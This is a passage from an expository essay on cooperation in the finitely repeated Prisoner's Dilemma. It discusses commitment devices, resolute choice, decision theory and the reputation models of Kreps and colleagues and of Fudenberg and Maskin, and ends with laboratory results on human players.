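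If both players have committed in this way, defecting in round 99 earns 3 points and then 1, while cooperating earns 2 and then 2. Neither player gains by defecting, so they can cooperate for all 100 rounds. If one player does not commit, hoping to defect in round 100 against a partner that cannot, the committed player foresees this and defects in round 99. If the uncommitted player defects before round 100, its partner never cooperates again, so it earns at most 200 points. Either way, the uncommitted player earns no more than it would have by committing.

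According to Briata, García-Jurado and colleagues extended the result in 2000. They showed that with such commitments and enough repetitions, an equilibrium can support any outcome that gives every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. In this game that is 1 point per round, so very uneven splits are possible as well as full cooperation. Renou's *Commitment games* (2009) also finds that commitment can make a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma efficient, although the one-round game fails the usual condition for this. Milchtaich and Weiss explain that condition in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (2002): the one-round game must have two equilibria with different payoffs for each player, so that players can use the better one in the last round as a reward and the worse one as a punishment. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one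 equilibrium, so without commitment players have nothing to reward or punish with. *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, shows that players can gain still more from commitments that depend on each other's commitments.

All these results assume that the commitments are enforced. They show that players would want to bind themselves, but not that a player who had merely decided on a strategy would follow it through the last round.

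### Exploited, but better off

In the discussion of his 2008 post, Yudkowsky asked whether you are really exploiting an "irrational" opponent who ends up better off. He also asked whether you wouldn't end up wishing you were stupider, so that someone could exploit you too.

The tit-for-tat player finishes behind the responder, 198 to 201, but two players who know each other to be classical game theorists get only 100 each. A commenter named George objected that in all such cases the harm comes from being known to be rational, not from rationality itself. The reply was that if you can change what others know about you only by actually ceasing to be rational, and doing so leaves you better off, then remaining rational does harm you. George's distinction matters when a player can merely appear to play tit-for-tat, but it doesn't help when the responder can verify the strategy, because the player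 must then actually have it. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies a related advantage that players can gain by following one rule of thumb across several different games when their opponents may observe this.

But being better off does not settle whether a player is exploited. The responder that faces 50 opening defections does one point better than under constant defection, while the other player gains 148, and most people would call that exploitation. The tit-for-tat player's position is different because it gets nearly all of what it would have got from full cooperation, and gives up two points so that the responder can gain one. Yudkowsky's question is a good reply to the claim that tit-for-tat is foolish because it can lose to its opponent, but it is a poor general test of fairness, since a bargain can leave both parties better off and still be very unequal.

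### Why the player might not go through with it

By round 100 the tit-for-tat player has received 198 points and can lose none of them, and defecting would add one more.

Round 100 is not even the most tempting round. If the player breaks off earlier and the responder then defects to the end, the player's totals are as follows:

| Round in which the player first breaks tit-for-tat | Player's total |
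|---|---|
| 97 | 198 |
| 98 | 199 |
| 99 | 200 |
| 100 | 199 |
| Never | 198 |

The responder still cooperates in round 99, so the player can collect 3 there by defecting, and 1 in the last round. A responder that wants to verify tit-for-tat must therefore rule out defection in rounds 98, 99 and 100. Up to round 96, defecting would lower the player's own total, so the responder can rely on the player's self-interest as long as the player expects to be trusted for the remaining rounds.

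The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in his 1983 toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will detect whether you intend to drink it. If you do, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. The terms forbid you to arrange a penalty for not drinking or to have someone hypnotise you. But tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this now, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

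MacIntosh, in *Preference's Progress* (1991), lists the toxin puzzle among writings on nuclear deterrence. In the deterrence problem, someone who hates harming people wants to threaten retaliation but would have no reason to retaliate once the threat had failed. MacIntosh says that deterrence and the Prisoner's Dilemma both involve a worthwhile commitment to an act that is not itself worth doing.

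In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for an intention, even if the person later abandons it. In the repeated game, the responder cares about the move itself, so a sincere intention is worth nothing to the responder if it expects that intention to collapse in round 100. The value of being trusted also depends on how many rounds the weakness affects. For a player certain to follow tit-for-tat in the first 99 rounds, being trusted in the last is worth 1 point. For a player that will drop any plan as soon as doing so earns it more points, being trusted is worth 98 points, the difference between 198 and 100.

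### Binding the later self

On the orthodox view, only a binding device can ensure that the player keeps its last move. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that committing yourself in this sense turns your future self into an automaton that executes your plan instead of deciding in light of its information and goals at the time. A bound player cooperates in round 100 because it has no alternative. The responder can therefore rely on the move, and the question of whether a free player should make it doesn't arise.

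The device must be in place before the responder decides whether to trust it, just as an agent facing Newcomb's problem must commit itself before the predictor makes its prediction. A participant in the discussion *is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* adds that an agent who rewrites itself too late to influence one predictor may still benefit when it faces later ones.

A device can also leave the choice open but penalise defection enough to deter it. Briata studies commitments in which each player declares beforehand that it will accept a penalty for going outside the strategies it has promised to use. In the 100-round game, a deposit that the player loses at its first departure from tit-for-tat would have to be worth more than 2 points, because the best breach raises its total from 198 to 200. That is small compared with the 98 points at stake. With this deposit, the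 player cooperates in round 100 because defecting would lower its total, and the responder needs to check the deposit instead of the player's character. But a third party has to hold the deposit and collect it, and humanity and a paperclip maximiser in another universe don't have one.

### Does a rational disposition make its acts rational?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that an agent could carry out such commitments freely. He described "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with others of the same disposition and defect against everyone else. If two of them recognise each other in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they both cooperate and do better than two ordinary maximisers. His argument depends on how well such agents can read each other's dispositions.

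In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), MacIntosh splits the argument into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is rational to adopt the disposition to cooperate, because having it brings the best result. The second is that it is rational to act on a disposition or intention if it was rational to adopt it. The conclusion is that it is rational to cooperate, even though defecting would bring a better result when the time comes to act.

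MacIntosh uses Gauthier's own standard to argue against the second step. Before the other player has acted, the most profitable disposition is a cooperative one. Afterwards, that disposition can only make the agent cooperate at a loss, so the most profitable disposition is then one to defect. If acts are rational when they come from the most profitable disposition, the agent should now change its disposition and defect. Others can foresee this and will not cooperate.

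One could answer that the disposition must be irrevocable, because a revocable one would not have persuaded anyone. MacIntosh agrees that an irrevocable disposition would produce cooperation, but says it would do so by force. The agent would be acting on a disposition that was once rational to have but no longer is, so this is the same kind of case as the binding device.

A further defence is that an agent should act on the disposition that was best to adopt *for* this choice when the disposition could still influence the other player. MacIntosh replies that there are then two such dispositions, one that was best to adopt before the other player acted and one that is best to adopt afterwards. He thinks the agent should act on the later one because it takes account of the new circumstances.

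This last step is the weak point in his criticism, because Gauthier denies that the agent's latest circumstances should always decide. MacIntosh concedes that if the principle picked out only the earlier disposition, cooperating from it might be a free and rational choice, but he thinks nothing in the idea of a profitable disposition singles it out. A defender of Gauthier can say that an agent who always follows the latest verdict will predictably be worse off. MacIntosh can say that this was a reason to bind oneself earlier, but is no reason to lose a point now. Neither reply refutes the other without assuming what is in dispute.

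Even if Gauthier is right about dispositions, his constrained maximiser would not play naive tit-for-tat in this game. The responder intends to defect in round 100, so it lacks the cooperative disposition, and a constrained maximiser defects against players who lack it. A defence of the tit-for-tat player's last move has to apply the general principle to a different disposition, which is to return the responder's 99th move even when the responder is about to defect. The player gains the responder's cooperation in round 99 by having this disposition.

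Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, objects that constrained maximisation does not fit within orthodox game theory. Beckmann treats preferences as whatever determines choice, and requires the description of an outcome to include everything that matters to the player. A player that freely cooperates in round 100 must therefore have preferred to do so, and the payoff table misstated its preferences. Beckmann concludes that Gauthier-style solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma either turn into the orthodox theory or conflict with its basic concepts. This is a good reason not to call cooperation in round 100 a solution of the original game, but it doesn't settle whether a real agent, whose reasons change over time, could cooperate in that round.

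### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can be resolute. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the outset and later carries it out because it was the plan, even when it would otherwise choose differently. McClennen contrasted this with "sophisticated" choice, in which agents predict what they will want later and settle for the best plan they expect to follow.

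The sophisticated player in the 100-round game predicts that it will defect in round 100. If the responder knows this, backward induction leads the sophisticated player to defect in every round and score 100 points. The resolute player follows tit-for-tat to the end and scores 198. Both started with the same preferences, and the resolute player does much better by them.

Orthodox decision theorists rely here on separability, the principle that an agent at any stage of a plan should evaluate the rest of it as if the choice had just begun there, considering the past only where it has changed the options or payoffs. A player who follows this principle in round 100 compares a payoff of 0 with a payoff of 1 and defects. McClennen rejected the principle, partly because agents who follow it do worse by their own standards. Beckmann also discusses an analogy that supports McClennen, in which an agent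 whose earlier and later selves each do what is best at the time can fail to coordinate with itself, much as two players can fail to coordinate with each other.

The analogy with two players has a limit. The player in round 100 prefers 198 points to 100, so it can endorse having been resolute for the first 99 rounds. But it also prefers 199 to 198, and it will get 199 if it now gives up its resolve. McClennen can say that the responder would never have trusted a player capable of doing so, which is true if the responder read the player correctly. This explains why few players will reach round 100 with both the trust and the freedom to betray it, but any player that does must still decide whether to defect.

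A resolute agent also need not keep every plan. Suppose the player discovers in round 98 that the responder never inspected it and has been cooperating out of habit. The plan to keep the last move was meant to secure the responder's cooperation, but that cooperation never depended on it. A resolute agent could then reconsider the plan without giving up its general policy, while a naive tit-for-tat program would follow its rule regardless.

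### Changing what the player wants

MacIntosh's own solution keeps the orthodox standard of rational action, on which an act is rational if it best serves the agent's preferences. But an agent can also have good reason to change those preferences. He proposes that it is rational to keep a set of preferences only if having a different set would not serve the current ones better. For example, someone who wants a short prison sentence has a reason to change that preference if wanting something else would get them a shorter one.

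Simply becoming kinder would be a mistake, because the other player could exploit it. In his paper on cooperative solutions, MacIntosh considers an "other-regarding" ranking proposed by the economist Amartya Sen, under which an agent prefers to cooperate whatever the other side does. In the 100-round game, a player with this ranking would face constant defection and end with 0. Sen also proposed an "assurance" ranking, which puts mutual cooperation first and successful defection second. Two agents with this ranking will each cooperate if they expect the other to, but when they choose in secret, neither has a reason to start.

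So MacIntosh constructs a conditional ranking of preferences. The agent's first preference is to defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against anyone who would cooperate or defect unconditionally. Its second is mutual cooperation, its third is to cooperate with those whose first two preferences follow the same pattern, and its fourth is to defect successfully against them. Two agents who know that they both have these preferences can cooperate, and they do so because it is what they now want most.

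MacIntosh designed this ranking for a single round between two agents who can both change, and it does not produce a naive tit-for-tat player. The responder will defect in round 100, so a player with these preferences would defect too. The responder would anticipate this and defect in round 99, and so on back to the start. A tit-for-tat player needs a different preference, such as a dislike of breaking the copying rule that outweighs one point for each breach. It would then cooperate in round 100 by ordinary maximisation and resist the temptation to defect in round 99 as well.

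A new preference for returning cooperation is more stable than a disposition to return it in a player that still wants only points. In round 100, that player will see that it would score more without the disposition. A player that has come to care about returning cooperation won't see this as a reason to change back, because changing back would lead it to do something it now dislikes.

In Yudkowsky's example, though, humanity would have to care more about returning a paperclip maximiser's cooperation than about saving a million people. It would have a reason to become like this, since it would save 98 million more lives than under mutual defection. But few people could change like this just by deciding to, and the responder would need evidence that the change had happened and would last through round 100.

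Preferences may also change without anyone choosing to change them. In one of the models Milchtaich and Weiss study, each round of mutual cooperation makes the players care less about their own payoff and more about the average of both players' payoffs. After t − 1 rounds of unbroken cooperation, a player gives weight sᵗ⁻¹ to its own payoff and the remaining weight to the average, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of the change. One defection makes both players completely selfish again.

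With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player cooperates in the last round if it values the other player's points more than half as much as its own. In this model, that happens once the selfish weight falls below one third. The weight falls that far by round 100 if s is below about 0.989, so each cooperative round needs to reduce it by only a little over 1 per cent.

Milchtaich and Weiss model players who come to care about each other as they play. In this model, an equilibrium with cooperation in every round exists if cooperation is worthwhile in the first and last rounds. In more general versions, cooperation can fail in the middle, when the players do not yet care enough about each other and too few rounds remain to punish a defection. Milchtaich and Weiss cite experiments in which earlier play affected how people later behaved, but the tit-for-tat player cannot count on a paperclip maximiser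 coming to care about it.

### Payoffs that depend on the kind of decision one makes

Yudkowsky held that a player's payoff can depend on how it chooses as well as on which act it chooses, contrary to an assumption behind most of this debate. In a reply to the commenter Benja under the 2008 post, he described a class of problems, including Newcomb's problem, in which payoffs depend on the type of decision the agent makes, "being the person that you are". He also described a wider class in which payoffs depend on the decisions an agent would make in several situations. A Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to this wider class if the other player cares whether your cooperation is conditional on its own.

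Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* treats the decision-maker as a computation whose output may be correlated with other events. In round 100, the player therefore asks which output would be best, given that the responder has based its conduct on an accurate reading of the computation. If the computation outputs cooperation, the player gets 198 points. If it outputs defection whenever defecting would gain it points, the player gets 100. The player needs no binding device, provided it really reasons this way and the responder can tell.

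Keeping the plan can be the better policy even if the responder sometimes misjudges the player. Let q be the probability that the responder correctly distinguishes a player that keeps its plan to play tit-for-tat from one that drops it as soon as it would gain by doing so. The responder plays the best reply to tit-for-tat if it thinks the player will keep the plan, and otherwise defects throughout. A player that keeps the plan has an expected payoff of 198q + 99(1 − q). The other player has an expected payoff of 100q + 200(1 − q), since it can defect from round 99 if the responder misjudges it. Keeping the plan is better when q is above 101/199, or about 51 per cent.

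The reading must be more accurate if only the last move is in doubt. Suppose the player is certain to follow tit-for-tat for 99 rounds. If it will also keep the last move, it gets 198 when the responder reads this correctly and 197 when the responder wrongly expects a defection. If it will defect in round 100, it gets 197 after a correct reading and 199 after a mistaken one. Keeping the last move is then the better policy only when q is above two thirds, because a correct reading gains the player only one round of cooperation.

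These figures are a reason to be a player that keeps its plan. A causal decision theorist who has reached round 100 would still defect, just as such a theorist would take the extra thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem despite knowing that one-boxers end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz traces the dispute to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. The two sides agree on how many points each kind of player gets, but disagree about whether that number measures the rationality of the last move.

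The responder does not have to settle this disagreement, because it needs to know only what the player will do. Yudkowsky said that what matters in such problems is the type of decision, not the thinking that produces it, but that the other player may have to understand the thinking to know the decision. If a mechanical lock holds the player to tit-for-tat, the responder can examine the lock. If the player is relying on its own resolve, the responder has to find out how the player will reason in rounds 98, 99 and 100, when the player could gain for the first time by changing its mind.

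## Building a reputation when the strategy is only suspected

A responder that cannot inspect the other player may still think there is some chance that the player is using tit-for-tat. Game theorists call this probability the player's reputation, and the responder updates it as it watches the player move.

In the simplest case, the other player follows naive tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise defects in every round. Suppose the responder cooperates in round 1 and looks at what comes back. If the other player also cooperated, the responder gives its best reply to tit-for-tat and ends with 201. If the other player defected, the responder defects from then on and ends with 99. A responder that defects in all 100 rounds would have ended with 102 and 100 in these two cases. Trying cooperation therefore gains 99 points with probability q and otherwise loses 1. In general it beats constant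 defection when

q > (P − S) / [(N − 1)(R − P) + (P − S)].

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1/N, so the threshold is 10 per cent in a game of 10 rounds and 1 per cent in a game of 100.

The responder can also defect in round 1 and then decide whether to cooperate. Both players move at the same time, so the other player's first move shows whether it is tit-for-tat, whatever the responder plays. If the other player cooperated, the responder can restore cooperation by cooperating from round 2, and otherwise keep defecting. This plan scores 200 against tit-for-tat and 100 against the constant defector. Cooperating in round 1 instead scores 1 point more against tit-for-tat and 1 point less against the constant defector, so it is the better opening only when q is above ½. A 1 per cent chance of tit-for-tat makes cooperating in round 1 better than always defecting, but not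 better than this plan.

The delay works because tit-for-tat forgives. Grim trigger never forgives, so a responder that defects against it in round 1 can get no more than 102, and the 1 per cent threshold holds without qualification. The delay also relies on the untrustworthy player exposing itself in round 1, which a player that wanted to be trusted would not do.

### Why a rational player copies tit-for-tat

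If the responder will cooperate with anything that behaves like tit-for-tat, a player that wants only points should imitate it. A mimic that copies the responder for 98 rounds and defects in the last two gets 200 points from a responder that cooperates through round 99. The responder still gets 197, far more than the 100 it would get if both players defected throughout. However, if both players know that the mimic is rational, backward induction leads them to defect from the start.

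The same reasoning undermines reputations outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, describes the best-known case, the chain-store paradox, which he credits to Selten. A chain with outlets in 20 markets would like to fight the first rival that enters, to deter the other 19. In the last market it has no later rivals to deter, so by backward induction it shares every market peacefully. Rasmussen thinks the most successful solution is to let the players be unsure about each other.

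Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, did this for tit-for-tat. In their model one player is a genuine tit-for-tat player, unable to play anything else, with a small probability δ. Otherwise it is rational and wants only points. The responder is certainly rational. (Here δ is a probability about who the player is, not the chance of another round.)

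They give each player 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets a and the cooperator gets b, where a > 1, b < 0 and a + b < 2. Subtracting 1 from the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 puts them on this scale, with a = 2 and b = −1. Any stretch of mutual defection then adds 0 to each player's total.

The paper looks for sequential equilibria, in which each player always chooses the best move for the rest of the game given its beliefs. Players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

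Genuine tit-for-tat always copies the responder's previous move. A player that fails to do so even once makes it common knowledge that it is rational. Ordinary backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, so both players defect to the end and get 0.

In the 1982 model, a rational player that wants to keep its reputation must therefore copy defections as well as cooperation. If it cooperated after the responder defected, it would lose points at once and reveal that it was never tit-for-tat, so it retaliates. By contrast, Rasmussen points out that in an endless game between two players known to be rational, a player would rather overlook the first defection than retaliate and begin a long alternation of one-sided defections.

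Suppose the responder has just cooperated, n rounds remain, and it gives probability q to the other player being genuine tit-for-tat. It can cooperate until the other player defects and defect from then on. Against genuine tit-for-tat this earns 1 per round, or n in total. Against a rational player it earns at worst b, because the responder cooperates against a defection at most once. Its expected payoff is therefore greater than qn + b. If the responder defected in the previous round, it must first cooperate for one round in which the other player is certain to retaliate, so its expected payoff is at least q(n − 1) + 2b.

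These figures still hold if the rational player simply copies to the end. A player that copies can never finish more than a − b behind the responder, which is 3 points here, the same 3 that separate 198 from 201. So a rational player that has not exposed itself can count on at least

q(n − 1) + 3b − a.

Compare its two options after the responder has cooperated. If it defects, it gets at most a in this round and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates, it gets at least b in this round and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a from the next round on. Cooperating is certain to be better when

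n > (2a − 4b + 2q) / q.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the rational player copies tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than 2 + 8/q rounds remain, where q is the player's reputation. For a reputation of 10 per cent, the threshold is 82 rounds.

Genuine and rational players behave identically in those rounds, so the responder learns nothing about which type it faces, and q stays at δ. Even if the responder is 90 per cent sure that it faces a mimic, it has good reason to cooperate, because a mimic that still gains by copying tit-for-tat is as good a partner as a genuine tit-for-tat player.

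### How much cooperation the proof guarantees

The responder might still defect early on, but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it would lose 1 point for each early defection against a player that copies it, once cooperation resumes. Since the responder could instead cooperate until the late rounds, it will not accept many such losses. From this, Kreps and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on δ and the payoffs but not on N, and it holds in every sequential equilibrium. At δ = 0.1 it is roughly 270 rounds, which guarantees no cooperation in a game of 100 rounds but guarantees it in at least about 97 per cent of the rounds in a game of 10,000.

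They get a much better figure by leaving out equilibria that are Pareto-dominated, meaning that another equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. If an equilibrium includes an early defection, there is a better one in which the players skip it and carry on as if it had never happened. In the equilibria that remain, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds are left. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 this is 3 + 8/δ.

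| Probability of genuine tit-for-tat (δ) | Final rounds in which defection remains possible | Rounds of certain cooperation out of 100 | Rounds of certain cooperation out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 89 | 989 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 81 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 17 | 917 |
| 0.05 | 163 | 0 | 837 |
| 0.01 | 803 | 0 | 197 |

In a 100-round game, the result does not guarantee any cooperation when δ is below about 8 per cent, but cooperation may still occur there because the bound is loose. Kreps and colleagues illustrate this with δ = 1, where the responder is certain that the other player uses tit-for-tat, and with a = 1.5 and b = −1. Their formula then allows defection in the last 10 rounds, although such a responder should defect only in the last one. In the same verified case with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the formula allows 11 rounds of defection, while the exact answer is 1.

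The bound is loose partly because of how the proof compares defecting with cooperating. It assumes that a player receives *a* for defecting, which requires the responder to cooperate in that round, and *b* for cooperating, which requires the responder to defect. But the responder makes only one move. Whichever move that is, the player loses 1 point in that round by cooperating, while the proof allows for a loss of 3. Correcting this alone lowers the bound from 3 + 8/δ to 3 + 6/δ, or from 83 rounds to 63 when δ is 0.1.

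### The closing rounds

Kreps and colleagues describe the end of the game as very complex and do not work it out, but the last three rounds are simple enough to show what happens to a reputation.

A rational responder defects in round 100 whatever it has seen. A mimic therefore gains nothing by cooperating in round 99 or 100, and defects in both. In rounds 98 and 99, the responder knows that only a genuine tit-for-tat player will return its cooperation in the next round. Cooperating loses the responder 1 point and gains it 2 with probability q, so it will cooperate in those rounds only if q is at least ½.

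The responder will defect against a player that reaches round 98 with a reputation of only 10 per cent. The player's reputation cannot rise while mimics are certain to copy, because mimics and genuine players then behave alike. But mimics cannot all be certain to defect before round 98. If they were, the responder would assume that any player still cooperating was genuine and would cooperate in rounds 98 and 99, so a mimic could profit by cooperating a little longer.

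In the closing rounds, a mimic must sometimes copy and sometimes defect, and have no reason to prefer either. Each further round of cooperation is therefore some evidence that a player is genuine. Suppose that 10 players in 100 are genuine. Once 80 of the 90 mimics have defected, a player who is still cooperating has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine. *Revealed reputations in the finitely-repeated prisoners’ dilemma*, by Cox, Jones and colleagues, tests this account of reputation in the laboratory.

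### When the responder has seen through the mimic

Cooperation can survive even if the responder knows that the other player is only imitating tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues consider a rational player that does not know whether the responder has seen through the imitation. Even if the responder almost certainly has, the player copies tit-for-tat until near the end in the hope that the deception is working. The responder acts as if deceived because cooperation raises its own total too.

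They then add another layer, in which the player knows the responder has realised that it is not tit-for-tat, but the responder is not sure that the player knows this. The player keeps pretending anyway, and the responder goes along in case the player believes the pretence is working. The same argument works for any number of layers. Cooperation until near the end of a long game requires only that it is not common knowledge that the player is something other than tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues say that their qualitative results carry over to these cases but give no bounds for them.

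Crossman's hunch about layers of knowledge seems to hold up better than his arithmetic, because in the 1982 model a doubt at just one layer gives both players a reason to keep cooperating.

The effect of inspection depends on whether humanity knows what the maximiser found. If the maximiser secretly examined humanity and found a mimic, it would still have reason to cooperate for most of a sufficiently long game, provided humanity could not be certain what it had found. If the maximiser examined humanity openly and announced that result, both sides would defect from round 1.

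### Doubt about payoffs

In all these cases, the unusual player follows a rule. It may seem more natural for the responder to be unsure what the other player *wants*. Someone who agrees that the maximiser should be unsure about humans might be thinking that humans like fair dealing, rather than that they may be running a copying program.

Kreps and colleagues examine this kind of doubt in a second model. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator (a < 1 in their notation). In one equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects earlier, the other concludes that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both defect from then on. A continuous-time version of the model has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate throughout.

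Each player must be uncertain about the other's payoffs, however. Suppose everyone knows that the responder has ordinary payoffs, and only the other player's payoffs are uncertain. The responder will defect in round 100. The other player will also defect, because even a player that enjoys mutual cooperation would rather defect against a defector than cooperate with one. Nothing in round 99 can change this, so the same reasoning applies to round 99 and every earlier round. Kreps and colleagues report that defection throughout is the only sequential equilibrium for any doubt of this kind about just one player's payoffs.

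Doubt on both sides does not force either player to cooperate. Players with a < 1 have Sen's assurance ranking, and two such players who are certain of each other's tastes can still both defect because each expects the other to. Kreps and colleagues accept that one might favour the cooperative equilibrium because it is better for both players, but say that nothing guarantees it. By contrast, a chance that a player really is playing tit-for-tat limits the number of defections in every equilibrium.

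In Yudkowsky's example, humanity knows that the maximiser counts only paperclips. The maximiser may well suspect that humans enjoy cooperating, but this has no effect because the suspicion is one-sided. It would help humanity if the maximiser suspected that humans will return each move in kind, even when doing so loses them a million lives in round 100. Suspecting that humans wish to keep a copying rule for its own sake, as discussed in connection with MacIntosh, would help, because that wish concerns the sequence of moves and not the value of any single outcome.

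In *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) ask whether a player that cares only about its total payoff across rounds could behave exactly like tit-for-tat. Changing the payoffs in the table can easily produce a player committed to always cooperating or always defecting, but neither kind of player affects how rational players behave in the repeated dilemma. To get tit-for-tat, they also have to make the player uncertain about its own payoffs.

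They construct a "twin" of the tit-for-tat player. The twin is free to play anything, but it believes that its plan makes a real difference to its payoff only against certain very unlikely opponents. Given its beliefs about those opponents, tit-for-tat is the only plan it can rationally follow. The twin can replace the tit-for-tat player in the 1982 model without changing what the ordinary rational players do, and the extra opponents can be as improbable as one likes. A player can therefore suspect that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat without doubting anyone's rationality.

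The construction needs many invented opponents, especially in long games, and it assumes that players don't know their own payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open whether it works when all players know their payoffs, as humanity and the maximiser presumably do.

Reputation-building also fails if the possible payoffs are too close to the original ones. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that both players defect in every round if it is common knowledge that all payoffs lie within a certain distance of the dilemma's. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, any distance below half a point is small enough, because defecting is still the better move for every possible player, whatever the other player does. This holds for a game of any length, whereas a fixed chance of genuine tit-for-tat, however small, supports cooperation if the game is long enough.

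### Which unusual player the responder suspects

A maximiser that suspects humans always cooperate, or always defect, has no reason to cooperate itself. It has a reason only if it suspects that their later moves depend on what it does now.

Many rules meet this requirement, and they lead to very different results. The folk theorem for endless games states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than its minimax payoff, here 1 point per round. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove that a long game with a known end can produce nearly the same range of payoffs, depending on which unusual player the others think possible. The probability of that player can be arbitrarily small.

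Their simpler proof starts with a pattern of play that gives both sides more than mutual defection does. Each player is either sane or, with a small probability ε, "crazy". A crazy player follows the pattern until someone departs from it, then defects to the end. A sane player that breaks the pattern gets at most 3 points in that round and 1 in each later round. If it keeps to the pattern, it risks getting 0 in one round but has a chance ε of getting the pattern's payoffs for the rest of the game. When enough rounds remain, even a small chance outweighs the risk, so sane players follow the pattern too.

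If the pattern is mutual cooperation, the crazy player is a grim trigger player, and at ε = 0.1 the inequality in the proof requires about 30 remaining rounds. The pattern can also favour one side. Suppose one side defects twice in every five rounds while the other always cooperates. The favoured side then averages 2.4 points per round and the other 1.2. The disadvantaged side still prefers this to mutual defection, but by so little that the inequality requires about 145 remaining rounds at the same ε. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10 per cent chance that a player insists on this pattern is enough for sane players to follow it for more than 800 rounds.

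This resembles the case of the program that opened with 50 defections and still won the responder's cooperation, except that the responder had verified that program. Here each side only suspects the other of insisting on an unequal division, but a long game makes up for the lack of certainty.

Fudenberg and Maskin also give a more complicated proof for games in which players can punish each other more harshly than by returning to a one-round equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the harshest punishment, so the simpler proof covers the whole range.

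The two papers are consistent. Kreps and colleagues fix the suspected rule as tit-for-tat and prove a result that holds in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin choose a rule to suit the outcome they want and show that at least one equilibrium produces it. Their result means that a small doubt about the other player's rationality favours equal cooperation only if the doubt is about a player that returns cooperation on equal terms. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one can still argue for or against an outcome by asking how plausible the irrationality it requires is.

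There is some reason to expect tit-for-tat from human players, because it is short and easy to describe, and Kreps and colleagues note that it won a tournament of strategies run by Robert Axelrod. But Rasmussen cites a count of more than two billion strategies for each player in a game of just five rounds, and a 100-round game has far more. The 1982 result guarantees some cooperation over 100 rounds only if the responder assigns tit-for-tat a probability of more than 8 per cent. The model takes that probability as given, and a maximiser that has never met a human has no record of play from which to estimate it.

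## How people, programs and language models play up to a known last round

If people suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat, they should cooperate more with a fixed partner than with a new stranger each round, and less as the last round approaches. Andreoni and Miller found both in 1993, when they compared ten-round games with single rounds. They also varied how likely subjects thought they were to be facing a computer that played tit-for-tat.

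Camerer and Weigelt had tried to measure this kind of belief in 1988, in an experiment that Cox and colleagues summarise. One player decided whether to trust a second, who could return the trust or exploit it. Camerer and Weigelt gave a few second-movers payoffs that made returning trust the better choice. First-movers behaved as if another 17 per cent of second-movers would return trust even though exploiting it earned them more. In later sessions without these special payoffs, the reputation theory still predicted play well if first-movers held that 17 per cent belief. But when Neral and Ochs changed the payoffs in 1992, their subjects reacted in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

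### Single rounds against ten-round games

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, looked at individual pairs as well as averages, because a theory can get the average right and still misdescribe what each player does. Their subjects were students at the University of Iowa, and the payoffs were T = 1,000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0 points. Every 10 points raised a subject's chance of winning a dollar at the end of the round by one percentage point.

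Forty subjects played 20 single rounds, each with a different partner. The schedule of pairings ensured that no move could influence a later partner, even indirectly, and the subjects could check this. Another 30 subjects played ten single rounds for practice and then two ten-round games, each with one partner throughout.

| Type of play | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| Single rounds, first ten | 38% |
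| Single rounds, last ten | 22% |
| First ten-round game | 52% |
| Second ten-round game | 57% |

Cooper and colleagues explain cooperation in the single rounds by altruism, meaning that some people get satisfaction from cooperating that the payoff table leaves out. Reputation cannot explain it, because nobody had a reputation to protect. Someone who values the satisfaction at more than 350 points will cooperate whatever the partner does, while someone who values it at between 200 and 350 points will cooperate only if the partner seems likely enough to do the same. Most of the cooperators were probably conditional, since hardly anyone cooperated every time. In the last ten rounds, the researchers classed 12.5 per cent of the subjects as altruists.

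So few altruists could not have produced the results of the ten-round games on their own. If only altruists cooperated in round 1, and a pair continued only when both had done so, cooperation would fall after round 1 and then stay level. The observed rate was above 50 per cent in rounds 2 to 9, which would require more than 70 per cent of the subjects to be altruists, because both members of a pair have to be. But selfish players would then gain by cooperating too, because at these payoffs trying cooperation is better than constant defection once the chance of meeting a cooperative partner exceeds about 8 per cent.

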